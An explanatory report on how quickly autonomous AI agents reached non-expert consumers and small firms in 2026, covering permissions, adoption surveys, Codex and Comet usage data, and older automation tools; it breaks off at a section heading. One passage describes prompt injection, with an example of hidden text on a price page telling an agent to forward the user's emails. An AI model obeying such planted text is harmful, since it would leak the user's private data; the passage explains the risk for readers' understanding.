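# How fast autonomous AI agents spread to non-expert users, and what the spread changes

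## What is a self-running agent, and who is a non-expert user?

A self-running agent, or agent for short, is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking several actions on a user's behalf without instruction for each step. Someone might ask for a cheaper internet contract, and the agent reads the old bills, opens the provider's website and writes to customer service. Software developers adopted agents early, mainly to write code. During 2026 OpenAI, Meta and other companies began offering them to anyone with a consumer account. That offer reaches non-expert users, meaning people who can state what they want done but cannot inspect, configure or secure the agent doing it. Consumer agents leave much of the supervision to the user, so their spread to non-experts may also change what goes wrong, which attacks are worth attempting and who can notice the problems.

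Researchers differ slightly on what counts as an agent. *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025), a study from Harvard and the AI search company Perplexity, requires a system that plans and takes several steps towards a user's goal and affects something outside the conversation. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which catalogued 30 products, uses four tests instead of choosing a definition. A product had to be able to do most of a task without the user's input, make at least three tool calls on its own (requests from the AI model to another program, such as an email search), change things as well as look them up, and cope with vague instructions.

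### One internet bill, step by step

An agent contains a large language model, the same kind of system that produces a chatbot's answers, connected to tools such as a browser or an email account. The model turns the goal into a plan, acts by using a tool, then observes the result and keeps or revises the plan. Yang and colleagues take this description from ReAct, a 2022 framework for building agents. The cycle repeats without a new instruction from the user.

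The first everyday example in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, OpenAI's December 2026 announcement about its always-on assistants, is catching an unexpected rise in an internet bill and looking for a better deal. Suppose a retired teacher connects an email account and asks an agent to find out why the bill went up and get it back down. The task might run like this.

| Round | Plan | Act | Observe | Where the teacher can step in |
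|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find out what changed | Search the inbox and open the last two bills | The price rose from $60 to $75 when a discount ran out | Beforehand, by choosing which accounts the agent may read |
| 2 | The provider made no error, so look for a bargaining position | Sign in to the provider's website and compare rival prices | The contract has ended, and a rival charges $55 | By approving or refusing the sign-in |
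| 3 | Ask for the old price back | Write to the provider | The provider offers $62 in return for a new two-year contract | By changing or stopping the message before it goes out |
| 4 | Compare the offer with the goal | Accept it, or report back and wait | A confirmation or the teacher's answer arrives | By refusing the contract, if the agent asks first |

The teacher could foresee only the first round when typing the request. By the fourth, the agent faces a choice that the request did not settle, because a two-year contract would lower the bill but is a bad deal for someone who plans to move in the spring. Whether the teacher sees the offer before the agent accepts it depends on settings chosen earlier, perhaps weeks earlier and for another task.

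Staufer and colleagues borrow a scale that describes an agent's autonomy by the user's role, which runs from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. The teacher in the table is mostly an approver. With looser settings on the same product, the teacher would be an observer who reads about the new contract afterwards.

### Why an agent takes less skill than a macro and is harder to predict

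A chatbot could also have helped with the bill by explaining why such bills rise and drafting a complaint, but the teacher would have had to find the figures, send the message and deal with the reply. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, makes the same distinction using an office email. A chatbot helps with the wording, while an agent can in theory read a colleague's message, work out a reply and send it. The difference matters for safety because an agent's mistakes can do harm directly, as Staufer and colleagues point out, whereas a chatbot's usually do harm only once a person acts on them. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, since many chatbots now use tools to search the web. Staufer and colleagues leave plain web search out of their browser-agent category because it mostly retrieves and summarises information.

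The older way to hand a chore to a computer is a macro, a stored list of steps that a program repeats on command, familiar to many people from spreadsheets. A macro for the internet bill might open the provider's site every month, download the bill, compare the total with $60 and show a warning if it is higher. Someone has to know every step in advance. Recording tools spare the user from writing code, but the user must still carry out the whole procedure correctly once, and the recorded macro may well fail when the provider moves a button. It also could not handle round three, since nobody can record a negotiation that has not happened yet.

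An agent needs only a goal from its user. According to OpenAI's help page for *ChatGPT agent*, an earlier product, using it "does not require technical skills", which is a fair description of getting started. Staufer and colleagues included a product in their index only if it worked with little set-up and no software expertise.

A macro is predictable because the person who wrote or recorded it knows its steps, and they run the same way each time on the same input. An agent's model produces the steps during the task, partly in response to what it finds, so a reworded web page or an unexpected email can change what the agent does. Yang and colleagues quote an earlier definition of agents as systems that work towards goals "without their behavior being explicitly specified in advance". Because nobody has to specify the steps, a beginner can start in a minute but cannot check them beforehand,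 even with a better model that may make fewer mistakes.

### Where an agent runs and what it may do

A hosted agent runs on its provider's computers, with settings the provider controls. Meta's Muse is a hosted agent. Ortutay reports that it runs on a dedicated virtual machine, an isolated computer simulated in software, which also stores the user's data. A self-hosted agent runs on a machine the user controls, and the user has to install, update and secure it. The best-known example is OpenClaw, which became famous at the start of 2026. Some products have features of both types. For example, ChatGPT's desktop app can work with the files and programs on the user's own computer, but OpenAI writes the software and chooses the default settings.

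Permissions are the settings that determine what an agent may read or do in a connected account. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists four levels: always ask, allow reading, allow low-risk actions, and allow everything the app supports. The loosest level is not in the standard account-wide menu, but it may appear in an individual app's settings.

An approval prompt asks the user to confirm an action before the agent takes it. ChatGPT shows a card with the app and the proposed action, and according to OpenAI's help pages, the task pauses until the user has reviewed the action. The user can refuse, allow the action once or, for some personal accounts, allow such actions without further prompts. A single approval can therefore apply to more than one action. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) reports that after the user approves a saved login,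 an OpenAI assistant stays signed in to that website until the session expires or the user clears the browser's cookies.

A skill is a shareable package of instructions or code that adds an ability to an agent, much as an app adds one to a phone. OpenAI's nearest equivalent is the plugin, which connects ChatGPT to services such as Gmail or Slack. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) puts the number of available apps at more than 4,000. A user who cannot read a skill written by a stranger has to trust the stranger's competence and intentions.

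Prompt injection is text placed in a web page, message or file that an agent reads and wrongly follows as an instruction. In round two of the internet bill example, a page of rival prices might contain a line, invisible to a human reader, telling any visiting agent to forward the customer's recent emails to some address. The attack is possible because the model receives both the user's request and the page's contents as text and does not reliably separate them. *OpenAI Unveils ChatGPT Account Security Controls* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave ChatGPT a Lockdown Mode in June 2026 to curb this kind of data theft. According to Xcelcor, OpenAI says its protections against hidden instructions reduce the risk but do not remove it.

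### What makes a user non-expert

Whether someone is a non-expert user depends on how well they can inspect, configure and secure an agent, so age and occupation are poor guides. Inspecting an agent means looking through the record of its work and telling whether it did what the request meant. Configuring it means choosing permissions that fit the task, and securing it means limiting what a stranger could achieve through it. These tasks require a working knowledge of records, settings and threats, but not an understanding of the language model itself, which even specialists only partly understand.

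A non-expert user may know the task well but not understand the agent. A lawyer who uses an agent to sort correspondence will catch a misstated deadline in a draft faster than an engineer would, but may not know that a document from the other side could carry instructions to the agent. A shop owner can see at once that an order for 400 candles is wrong, but may have clicked "always allow" on the supplier account in the first week to stop the interruptions. The retired teacher with the internet bill can judge the provider's offer if it appears on the screen, but may not know which setting makes it appear. If the teacher had run a school's computer network for twenty years, the label "non-expert" would not fit.

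Developers can be experts or non-experts too. A programmer who can easily install, configure and inspect a self-hosted agent is still a non-expert in security if they leave its control page open to the internet or have never thought about hostile text in a code comment. Whether someone counts as an expert also depends on the agent. The provider of a hosted agent handles part of its security, so a person may know enough to run one safely but not nearly enough to run OpenClaw.

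Even a user who reads the permission settings carefully may not be able to tell whether a particular email will trigger a confirmation prompt. According to OpenAI's guidance on permissions, an action may need extra review when it can affect another service, expose sensitive information or be hard to undo, such as sending an email or deleting a file. Under the "allow low-risk actions" setting, a higher-risk action may lead to a request for confirmation or a refusal.

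The user mix, meaning the shares of experts and non-experts among an agent's users, is harder to measure than to define. Researchers usually have data on users' jobs and countries, not on whether they can read an activity log. Yang and colleagues sorted users of Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in agent, by occupation and found that 28% of those who had used the agent worked in digital technology. Counting all of that 28% as experts would be a mistake, though a smaller one than counting the other 72% as non-experts. Occupation is a rough stand-in for expertise, useful mainly for seeing how the mix is changing.

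### How agents reached the public

In 2025 the browser was one of the main ways for the public to try an agent. Perplexity released Comet on 9 July 2025 to subscribers on its $200-a-month plan and some people from a waiting list. Subscribers at $20 began to get it on 13 August, university students on 3 September and everyone else on 2 October. OpenAI released ChatGPT agent on 17 July. It had its own virtual computer for visiting websites, and combined a research tool with Operator, OpenAI's earlier system for using websites. One example relayed by MacRumors (2025) was planning a Japanese breakfast for four and buying the ingredients. By the end of the year OpenAI also had a browser, Atlas, which Staufer and colleagues place in the same category as Comet. OpenAI has since withdrawn ChatGPT agent, and it announced the retirement of Atlas in July 2026.

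OpenClaw, which drew wide attention in January 2026, was open-source software that people installed on their own machines and instructed through ordinary messaging apps. No large company hosted it. Staufer and colleagues say that OpenClaw and Moltbook, a social network for agents, raised both attention to agents and concern about them higher than before. Much of the concern was about security.

Later that year, the large companies mainly launched hosted agents for consumers. On 9 July OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Work, which can work on a project for hours across a user's apps and files, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026). The company built it on the technology of Codex, its coding agent, which put a developers' tool inside a consumer app. On the web and on phones, it went first to organisations and the most expensive personal plan, then within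 days to cheaper paid plans. The desktop version was open to free users too. On 8 September Meta launched Muse for adults in the United States, through a separate app and WhatsApp.

OpenAI announced dots on 29 September. A dot is an assistant inside ChatGPT that has its own cloud computer and keeps working between conversations. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, the first release was limited to the Pro and Business Premium plans, with a trial version for large organisations, and excluded Pro users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. On 2 December the company extended dots to those countries and to the Plus plan worldwide. That lowered the minimum price for an individual from $100 a month to $20 (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*).

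OpenAI's pitch for dots changed as the price fell. At the September launch, CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* listed travel and budgeting alongside debugging computer systems and writing code. The December announcement listed the internet bill first, then a refund on a television that had gone on sale and an apartment search. Perplexity took twelve weeks to extend Comet from its $200 plan to everyone, and OpenAI took nine to bring dots from $100 to $20. Muse, where it is available, can watch listings and flag missed emails for free.

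## How many ordinary people and small businesses use agents now?

A lower price means more people could use an agent, but it is hard to find out how many do. Three surveys from 2026 put the share at 8%, 16% and 68%. The 8% comes from Channel V Media, a New York public relations firm that asked American adults about "agentic AI" (Rijo, 2026, *40% of Americans would let AI agents act for them*). EY (2026), the accounting and consulting group, got 16% by asking people in 23 countries and territories about AI that acts without human intervention. SEON, which sells fraud prevention software, found that 68% of American adults use an AI agent for a personal task at least once a week (Bacudo, November 2026, *US consumers embrace AI agents but fear money risk*).

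All three figures are adoption shares, meaning the part of a given population that used an agent in a given period. They differ mostly because of what counts as an "agent".

### Why one survey finds 8% and another 68%

The gap between the two American surveys is too large to be due to chance, which would typically move the results of random samples this size by one or two percentage points.

Channel V Media surveyed 7,675 adults in June 2026. The firm describes the sample as nationally representative, but its release does not include how the questionnaire defined an agent, and the 8% refers to current use without a stated period. The figure is also slightly uncertain because Rijo found 7% in the email that pitched the survey to journalists and 8% in the release. Channel V Media sells advice on how brands can appear in AI answers, so it benefits if agents look popular. That makes its low figure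 a little easier to trust than a high one would be.

SEON benefits too, since it sells businesses a way to tell helpful agents from harmful ones. It surveyed 2,026 adults online and weighted the answers to match the US population on nine demographic variables, which is respectable practice. But on the best evidence available, 68% is more than the share of Americans who use chatbots. The nonpartisan Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 adults in February for *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). About half did not use chatbots, and only about a quarter used one daily.

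Chatbot use has surely grown since February, but probably not by enough to reach SEON's figure for weekly use of agents. Among the non-users in the Pew survey, 5% thought it highly likely that they would use a chatbot within a year, and another 16% thought it somewhat likely. If everyone in both groups had started by November, about 60% of adults would have been using chatbots at any frequency, which is still below SEON's figure.

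The most likely explanation is that many of SEON's respondents were thinking of something else, such as a chatbot, a smart speaker or the AI summaries above search results, which six in ten adults in the Pew survey read. SEON's other results fit this explanation. Only 34% of its respondents would give an agent access to their calendar, so at least half of the supposed weekly users would not, and it is hard to get much done with an agent without that kind of access.

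People were already using the word "agent" loosely a year earlier. According to EMARKETER's *One-third of US adults use AI agents for discovery*, 33% of American adults in July 2025 regularly or frequently used "personal AI agents" to discover or interact with brands, even though Comet and ChatGPT agent both came out only that month.

EY's 16% is broad for another reason. The survey, published in March 2026, asked 18,152 people about the previous six months. Its examples of delegation include self-driving vehicles and taxis (used by 9%), AI agents that buy products (10%), and AI that refills a shopping cart or manages banking tasks (11%). A driverless taxi arguably meets the literal definition of a self-running agent, but it cannot read the passenger's email or sign a two-year contract. A shopping cart that refills itself every month may only be following a fixed script.

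EY also gave each of the 23 markets equal weight, so Denmark counts for as much as India. The result is an average of markets and provides little information about any one of them. In the eight markets that EY calls pioneers, which include India, Brazil and South Korea, 24% had used autonomous AI. For India, Brazil, Japan and mainland China, the results describe internet users rather than the whole population.

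Channel V Media's 8% is therefore the closest of these figures to the share of Americans who used a self-running agent in mid-2026. It may still be too high, because some people who ticked "agentic AI" probably meant a chatbot.

### What the Codex records show

Company records show what people did with a product, so they do not depend on how survey respondents define an agent. The most detailed study of this kind, *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), covers Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which people increasingly also use for office work. It compares individuals on personal plans, from free to Pro, with people on Business and Enterprise plans and with OpenAI's own staff. Automated classifiers sorted the requests, so the researchers did not read the messages.

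Fewer than 1% of individual users who used ChatGPT or Codex in the 28 days before mid-June 2026 used Codex. Among organisational users the share was 17.3%, and at OpenAI almost everyone used Codex every week. Pew found that 44% of American adults use ChatGPT. If they resemble ChatGPT's other users, fewer than 0.5% of American adults would have used Codex on a personal plan in that period.

That is far below 8%, even though both figures are from June. Part of the difference must come from other companies' agents and from agent features inside ordinary products. Rijo notes, for example, that Google's AI Mode has made restaurant reservations for American users since November 2025. ChatGPT also does some agent-like work. Johnston and colleagues found that 21.9% of exchanges in ChatGPT used at least one external tool in the week before 11 June, compared with 60.3% in Codex. Tool use is a crude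 measure of agent-like work, because a single web search counts, but it shows that much Codex use was plain conversation and that some ChatGPT use was not.

The few individuals who used Codex used it heavily. They made up less than 1% of active individual users, but Codex produced 16.5% of the output that individuals received from ChatGPT and Codex, measured in tokens (the small units of text that a model reads and writes). The average Codex user therefore got at least about twenty times as much output from Codex as the average individual got from ChatGPT. Codex's share of output was 63.3% among organisational users and 99.8% among OpenAI's staff.

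#### Who counts as a non-developer

To find out whether Codex was spreading beyond programmers, the researchers used a classifier to label every request as software development, other work or personal use. They then gave each user the label that appeared most often in that user's requests over the previous 30 days, using the latest request to break ties. Software development made a user a "Developer", office tasks such as editing documents and analysing spreadsheets made them a "General Knowledge Worker", and hobbies, personal finance and education put them under "Personal". When the researchers checked the labels against the job titles of a small sample of employees, they found that the classifier had put over 90% of the engineers among the developers and over 90% of the sales staff among the knowledge workers.

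The check is reassuring about engineers and salespeople, but it is less helpful for finding non-expert users, because the label depends on the task and not on what the person knows. A florist who asks Codex to build a booking website counts as a developer, even if the florist can't read the code, while a security engineer who uses it to plan a holiday counts as a personal user. The florist's case may well be more common, since building software without knowing how to program is one of the main attractions of such tools. If so, the study undercounts non-experts.

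The study's most quoted result is the growth among non-developers since August 2025. Sources give two figures for it, 137-fold and 189-fold, and the study charts personal and organisational accounts separately. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents*, reports the 137-fold figure and points out that every measurement comes from OpenAI.

Both multiples start from a tiny base. According to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026), about 20% of Codex's more than 5 million weekly users on 2 June were knowledge workers, or roughly one million people. Dividing a million by 137 or 189 gives a starting point of 5,000 to 7,000 people worldwide. This estimate is rough because the study counts everyone active within 28 days, rather than weekly, and includes personal users among the non-developers, but the order of magnitude is probably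 right. OpenAI's statement that the number of knowledge workers was growing more than three times as fast as the number of developers is a more useful guide to how the user mix was changing.

The method may also exaggerate the growth. Johnston and colleagues labeled people by what they did in the 30 days before 11 June 2026, then traced activity back to 2025. Someone who tried Codex on a spreadsheet in August 2025 and gave up would have no label and would apparently be missing from the starting count. If many early users left, the true growth multiple is smaller.

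#### Wide adoption and deep use

Within organisations, a few people use agents heavily and the rest use them much less. The average engineer outside OpenAI received 26.8% of their output from Codex, but Codex produced 88.3% of the output that engineers received as a group. For legal staff the figures were 1.9% and 17.6%, which means that most legal staff with access had barely used Codex, while a few had given it a lot of work.

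People who kept using Codex gave it larger tasks. The share of active individual users who sent at least one request that would have taken an experienced person eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% by May 2026. A model estimated those times, using a 0.1% sample of individual users who had agreed to let OpenAI train on their data. Still, 63.9% of individual users ran no agents in parallel during the week the researchers examined.

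Non-technical departments at OpenAI caught up quickly. In January 2026, legal and recruiting staff hardly used Codex. By early April, it produced about 20% of the output in such late-adopting departments, and within another month, about 75%. These staff had training sessions, unlimited use and colleagues who built the product. A dentist's office has none of those advantages, and the researchers call OpenAI unrepresentative.

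OpenAI employed or paid all the study's authors, including David Holtz of Columbia and Prasanna Tambe of the Wharton School, who worked on it as paid contractors. OpenAI also chose what to measure, and nobody outside the company can rerun the analysis. The company's involvement is no reason to think the numbers are false, and the figure of under 1% is unflattering to it. The data end on 11 June, four weeks before ChatGPT Work launched.

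### From 5 million to 35 million weekly users

OpenAI's public counts continue past that date. The count was 1.6 million in early March (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI sees Codex users spike to 1.6 million*), and the count of more than 5 million followed on 2 June. On 21 July the company announced 10 million, nearly double the number at the start of that month (鲍, *OpenAI智能体用户突破1000万，ChatGPT Work发布后需求翻倍*). The count was 20 million in late August (虎嗅网, 2026, *OpenAI Codex活跃用户破2000万，Claude Code增速放缓*) and over 35 million at OpenAI's developer conference on 29 September (IT之家, 2026, *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景*).

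| Date in 2026 | Users | Products counted |
|---|---|---|
| Early March | 1.6 million | Codex |
| 2 June | Over 5 million | Codex |
| 21 July | 10 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work |
| Late August | About 20 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work |
| 29 September | Over 35 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work |

The change in the right-hand column matters because a line drawn from June to September would join two different measures. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work on 9 July, it also merged the separate Codex app into ChatGPT's desktop app, according to 董 in *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万*. After that, a person could become an agent user by switching modes in a program that was already open. This is real adoption if the person then delegates a task, but it is a weaker sign of interest than installing Codex used to be.

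字母榜's *每天增长100万用户，Codex总算扬眉吐气了* (2026) criticised the July milestones on several grounds. OpenAI had not said what a person must do to count as active, or over what period. It combined the figures for the two products and did not separate newcomers from Codex users who had moved to the new app. It also celebrated the milestones by resetting everyone's usage limits, and it suspended a five-hour cap for several paid plans, which encouraged people to try more. The September report at least specifies that it counts weekly users.

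An outside estimate of growth over the summer is much lower than OpenAI's. The tracking company TickerTrends, cited by 虎嗅网, put Codex's growth at 20.8% over the four weeks to 10 August, while OpenAI's own count doubled between 21 July and late August. The periods differ, and most of the new users may have gone to ChatGPT Work, which a tracker of Codex would miss. Sources also differ on which products the 20 million figure covers. The head of Codex attributed it to Codex, while internal figures obtained by CNBC gave about the same number for OpenAI's coding and work agents together.

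OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gives 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users on the same day, so the 35 million who used one of the two agents in a week were about 3% of the total. The June study's figure for individuals was under 1% over four weeks. The comparison is loose because the 35 million include people on work accounts, but the share clearly rose over the summer. A rise of a few percentage points is far too small to explain the difference between an 8% survey result in June and a 68% result in November.

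Many of the 35 million are probably not programmers. At the start of June, Codex had at most about 4 million developers, if a fifth of its users were knowledge workers. Even if that number had quadrupled by the end of September, 19 million of the 35 million, more than half, would not be developers. Quadrupling seems high, because growth at Claude Code, Anthropic's rival coding agent, had slowed by August. 虎嗅网 attributes the slowdown to a shortage of new developers who were easy to win over.

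No count of dots users had appeared by early December. The September total dates from the day OpenAI announced dots, and it leaves out Meta's Muse and every other company's agent. In December OpenAI again reported more than 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users and said that more than 100 million people pay for it (DoNews, *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*). Dots come only with some paid plans, so at most about a twelfth of ChatGPT's users could have them. Pro subscribers got dots first, and OpenAI told reporters that they "represent the power user audience" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). People who used dots before 2 December were therefore a poor sample of ordinary people.

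### How Comet's early users differed from later ones

The study of Comet by Yang and colleagues is older than the Codex study, but Comet is closer to a consumer product. The study covers desktop users between 9 July and 22 October 2025. The researchers calculated overall rates from the records of all Comet users, who numbered in the millions, and took occupations from a random sample of 100,000 users. They also classified every request made to the agent by a separate random sample of 100,000 people who had used it.

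Digital technology workers were 28% of the agent's users and made 30% of the requests. Together with people in academia, finance, marketing and entrepreneurship, they accounted for over 70% of both users and requests. Most of these people sit at a computer all day, and they had chosen to install an AI browser. Use was higher in countries with higher incomes and more years of schooling.

Their requests were more ordinary than their jobs. Personal tasks made up 55% of requests, professional ones 30% and educational ones 16%. The most common single task was help with course exercises, at 9%, and shopping for goods also accounted for 9%. Computer programming was one small category among many in the researchers' classification. So a technically minded group was already using an agent largely as a consumer would, a year before Meta and OpenAI advertised such uses to everyone.

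People who got Comet at its July launch were twice as likely to use its agent as those who got it at the general release on 2 October, and they made nine times as many agent requests per person. Some of that gap may be because the data cover fifteen weeks for the July group and three for the October group. Enthusiasm probably explains much of the rest, since people who pay $200 a month or join a waiting list tend to already have uses in mind for the product.

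Of everyone who adopted the agent during the study, 60% did so in the three weeks after its general release on 2 October, but those weeks accounted for 50% of the requests. A headcount therefore overstates how much of an agent's work comes from newcomers. In the Codex records, too, a small group of individuals generates a large part of the output. If new users are less expert on average, non-experts' share of users rises sooner than their share of tasks.

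### Small businesses

There is much less evidence on small firms. Surveys of agents in business usually cover managers at companies large enough to have a technology budget. PwC found in May 2025 that 79% of 300 senior executives said their companies were already adopting AI agents, but a company with 50,000 employees could count as adopting them if one team were running a trial. In a 2025 Deloitte poll of finance and accounting professionals, described in Brookings' *How are Americans using AI*, 13.5% of the respondents' firms were using agentic AI. Firms with their own finance professionals are usually bigger than a café or a plumbing business, though some small firms employ them too.

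Official statistics don't show what share of small businesses use agents. The US Census Bureau and Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, both publish AI use by firm size, but their headline measures cover AI in general. A bakery that drafts its flyers with a chatbot counts the same as one whose agent orders the flour. Eurostat's headline figures also leave out firms with fewer than ten employees, a group that would include most owners who run everything themselves. These surveys can still show whether small firms lag behind large ones in using AI.

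OpenAI says that 2.5 million businesses use its products, according to IT之家, but the figure isn't broken down by business size or use of agents. The Codex study's figure of 17.3% of organisational users can't replace that breakdown, because it is a share of people, all at organisations that already pay for ChatGPT, and one large software company could contribute thousands of them.

Meta's count is closer to the small firms in question. Meta says over one million businesses use its Business Agent, which answers customers' messages. Whether they are all using an autonomous agent depends on what it is allowed to do after reading a message. If a customer asks a florist's agent whether the shop opens on Sunday, the agent looks up the hours and replies. That takes one step and changes nothing outside the conversation, so a system that does only this is a chatbot and fails the tests that Staufer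 and colleagues used for their index of agents.

Another customer wants to move a wedding delivery from Saturday morning to Friday night. If the agent checks the van's schedule, changes the booking, charges the late fee and confirms, it is a self-running agent by any reasonable definition. The florist didn't tell it to take any of those steps and may not learn about them until a few hours before the delivery. A count of businesses includes both kinds of florist, so one million is best read as an upper limit on how many use Meta's product as a self-running agent. The true number may be far lower.

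### A best estimate for late 2026

A reasonable estimate is that 2% to 10% of American adults used a self-running agent at least once in a given month of late 2026. The low end starts from OpenAI's records. If 3% of ChatGPT's users used its agents weekly, and 44% of American adults use ChatGPT, then 1.3% of adults used them weekly. The estimate then adds people who used them monthly but not weekly, and customers of Meta, Anthropic, Google and others. The high end starts from the 8% survey result from June and allows for growth since. The lower half of the range seems more likely, because surveys that don't define "agent" tend to count chatbot use too. The worldwide share is smaller, since 35 million people are well under 1% of the world's adults.

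A reasoned guess is that 3% to 15% of small firms in rich countries use agents. The share of firms in which anyone uses an agent for the business is unlikely to be much lower than the share of adults who use one at all, particularly as many owners do the accounts and emails themselves. Deloitte's 13.5% is a rough guide to the upper end, but it should be adjusted down because small firms have less money and time for new software, and up because the poll is more than a year old. The range excludes firms that only have a bot answering questions about opening hours.

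| Estimate | What counts as use | Population | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | Current use of "agentic AI", undefined (Rijo) | US adults | June 2026 |
| 68% | Weekly use of an "AI agent" for a personal task, probably including chatbots (Bacudo) | US adults | Published November 2026 |
| 16% | AI acting without human intervention in the past six months, with driverless taxis among the examples (EY) | Adults in 23 markets | Published March 2026 |
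| Under 1% | Codex within 28 days (Johnston and colleagues) | Active individual users of ChatGPT or Codex | June 2026 |
| 17.3% | Codex within 28 days (Johnston and colleagues) | Active organisational users of ChatGPT or Codex | June 2026 |
| About 3% | Codex or ChatGPT Work within a week (IT之家) | ChatGPT users worldwide | 29 September 2026 |
| 13.5% | "Agentic AI" in use at the firm (Brookings) | Firms employing the finance professionals in Deloitte's poll | 2025 |
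| Best range, 2–10% | A self-running agent at least once in a month | US adults | Late 2026 |
| Best range, 3–15% | A self-running agent used for the business at least once in a month | Small firms in rich countries | Late 2026 |

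## How did macros, browser extensions and other automation tools spread?

A monthly share of 2% to 10% is hard to call high or low without a comparison. Agents are the latest of many tools that let ordinary people hand chores to a computer, and four older kinds have a long enough history to compare them with: office macros, browser extensions, services that run simple rules, and voice assistants. Their makers could usually count the people who had the tool, but researchers took much longer to find out what those people did with it.

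### Spreadsheets and the 55 million programmers

A spreadsheet formula is a very small program and a macro is a longer one, so researchers call the people who write them for their own work end-user programmers. *End User Software Engineering*, a survey of the field, distinguishes these people from professionals by their goals. Professionals are paid to ship and maintain software, while an accountant writes a program to get some other job done. Burnett and Scaffidi write in *End-User Development* that accountants don't leave this to professional programmers because the programmers know too little about accounting and take too long.

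For years the usual estimate of the number of end-user programmers in the United States was 55 million, a figure from software engineer Barry Boehm's 1995 prediction for 2005. Christopher Scaffidi, Mary Shaw and Brad Myers re-examined his method in *The "55M End-User Programmers" Estimate Revisited*. They found that he had estimated how many people would use a computer at work, and had assumed that the rate of computer use would never change. They used government employment data to make a new projection for 2012, and split the users into groups.

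| Group in American workplaces | Projection for 2012 | Share of computer users |
|---|---|---|
| Use a computer | 90 million | 100% |
| Use spreadsheets or databases | Over 55 million | About 61% |
| Describe themselves as programmers | Over 13 million | About 14% |
| Work as professional programmers | Under 3 million | About 3% |

The number 55 million reappeared by coincidence in the published version of the work, Scaffidi, Shaw and Myers (2005), but there it counts spreadsheet and database users. The paper calls them only potential programmers, which is sensible because many people just type numbers into a sheet that someone else designed. Later writers were less careful. For example, *A Study of Help Requested Online by Spreadsheet Users* cites the same projection for more than 50 million people who would "create" spreadsheets or databases.

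If nearly all the professionals are among the 13 million, then about 10 million other workers, or one computer user in nine, would have described themselves as programmers. This figure doesn't show how many people wrote macros, because a bookkeeper who records a macro to format the monthly report may not think of it as programming, and a scientist who programs every day may never use a macro. The number of Americans who wrote spreadsheet macros at work was presumably well below 55 million, but it can't be estimated more precisely from the projection.

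The projection also has no category for people who run macros without writing them. A clerk can automate a chore by clicking a "month end" button that a now-retired colleague built, without learning anything about automation. Such arrangements were probably common from the start. Bonnie Nardi and James Miller interviewed spreadsheet users for *An ethnographic study of distributed problem solving in spreadsheet development* and found that people with different levels of programming skill built spreadsheets together, sharing their knowledge of both the work and the software. An office could therefore benefit from macros even if only one person knew how to write them.

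Spreadsheets spread widely. In *Twinkling lights and nested loops*, Nardi and Miller cite sales of about five million spreadsheet programs in the few years after 1986. By 2010 Microsoft put the number of spreadsheet users worldwide at over 500 million. Almost all of them had access to the programming features, which were included with the spreadsheet. But to save time on a task they already knew how to do by hand, most would have had to learn a small programming language, or at least how to record a procedure without mistakes. Macro viruses later gave many offices a reason to restrict macros.

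### A third of Firefox users, or 85%?

A browser extension is a small program that adds a feature to a web browser, such as blocking advertisements or storing passwords. Installing one takes a couple of clicks and no programming, so extensions are a better test than macros of how far a tool spreads when someone else has already built it.

The best public numbers come from Mozilla, the non-profit organisation behind the Firefox browser, but they vary widely. Mozilla uses "add-ons" to mean both extensions and visual themes. In August 2009, its *How many Firefox users use add-ons?* gave the share of Firefox users with add-ons as "at least a third". Firefox contacted Mozilla's servers once a day for each installed add-on, so a person with ten add-ons accounted for ten of the 244.7 million messages the servers received on one June day. Two years later, *How many Firefox users have add-ons installed?*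 put the share at 85%, or more than 60 million people every day. In 2021 it was one-third again, according to TechRadar's *The most popular Firefox extensions of 2021 were both adblockers*.

The 2009 figure is a minimum, and Mozilla said in 2011 that it had known the true share was higher. The drop from 85% in 2011 to a third in 2021 is harder to explain. The 85% may be high partly because it covers only Firefox 4 in the first three months after its release, and people who update their browser promptly probably like to customise it too. It also counts people on the days they used Firefox, which gives more weight to heavy users. Some of the drop may be real, since browsers have gradually built in features that used to need an extension. A stricter definition can't be the reason, because the 2021 figure includes themes, while the 2011 figure excludes add-ons bundled with other software and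 the most popular kind of theme.

A reasonable guess is that between a third and a half of Firefox users use extensions over the long run. The share for all browser users is probably lower, because most Firefox users had already gone to the trouble of replacing the browser that came with their computer.

Growth in Firefox add-on downloads seems to have slowed within a decade. Tom's Hardware's *Firefox Add-ons Reach 3 Billion Downloads* reports that the first billion took 49 months from November 2004, the second took 20 and the third took 24. By 2012, more than 150,000 add-ons from over 25,000 developers were available, and the average Firefox user had five.

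Most of those add-ons had very few users. In 2021, Adblock Plus averaged 6.1 million daily users and uBlock Origin, another ad blocker, about 5 million. Facebook Container, which limits tracking by Facebook, had 1.7 million, according to Mozilla. In 2026, the password manager Bitwarden had about 945,000 users in Mozilla's store, and MyIP, an extension that displays the user's internet address, had 219.

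The ad blocker Adblock Plus was the most popular add-on in 2012, although the top five also included Firebug, a tool for web developers. By 2021 the two most popular extensions were both ad blockers. Ad blockers suit non-experts because they work as soon as they are installed and need no settings, and users can see the benefit on the next page they open. Although usage was concentrated, no single extension reached most people. The two leaders together had about 11 million users on an average day, when more than 100 million people had installed some extension or theme.

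### What people built with IFTTT and Zapier

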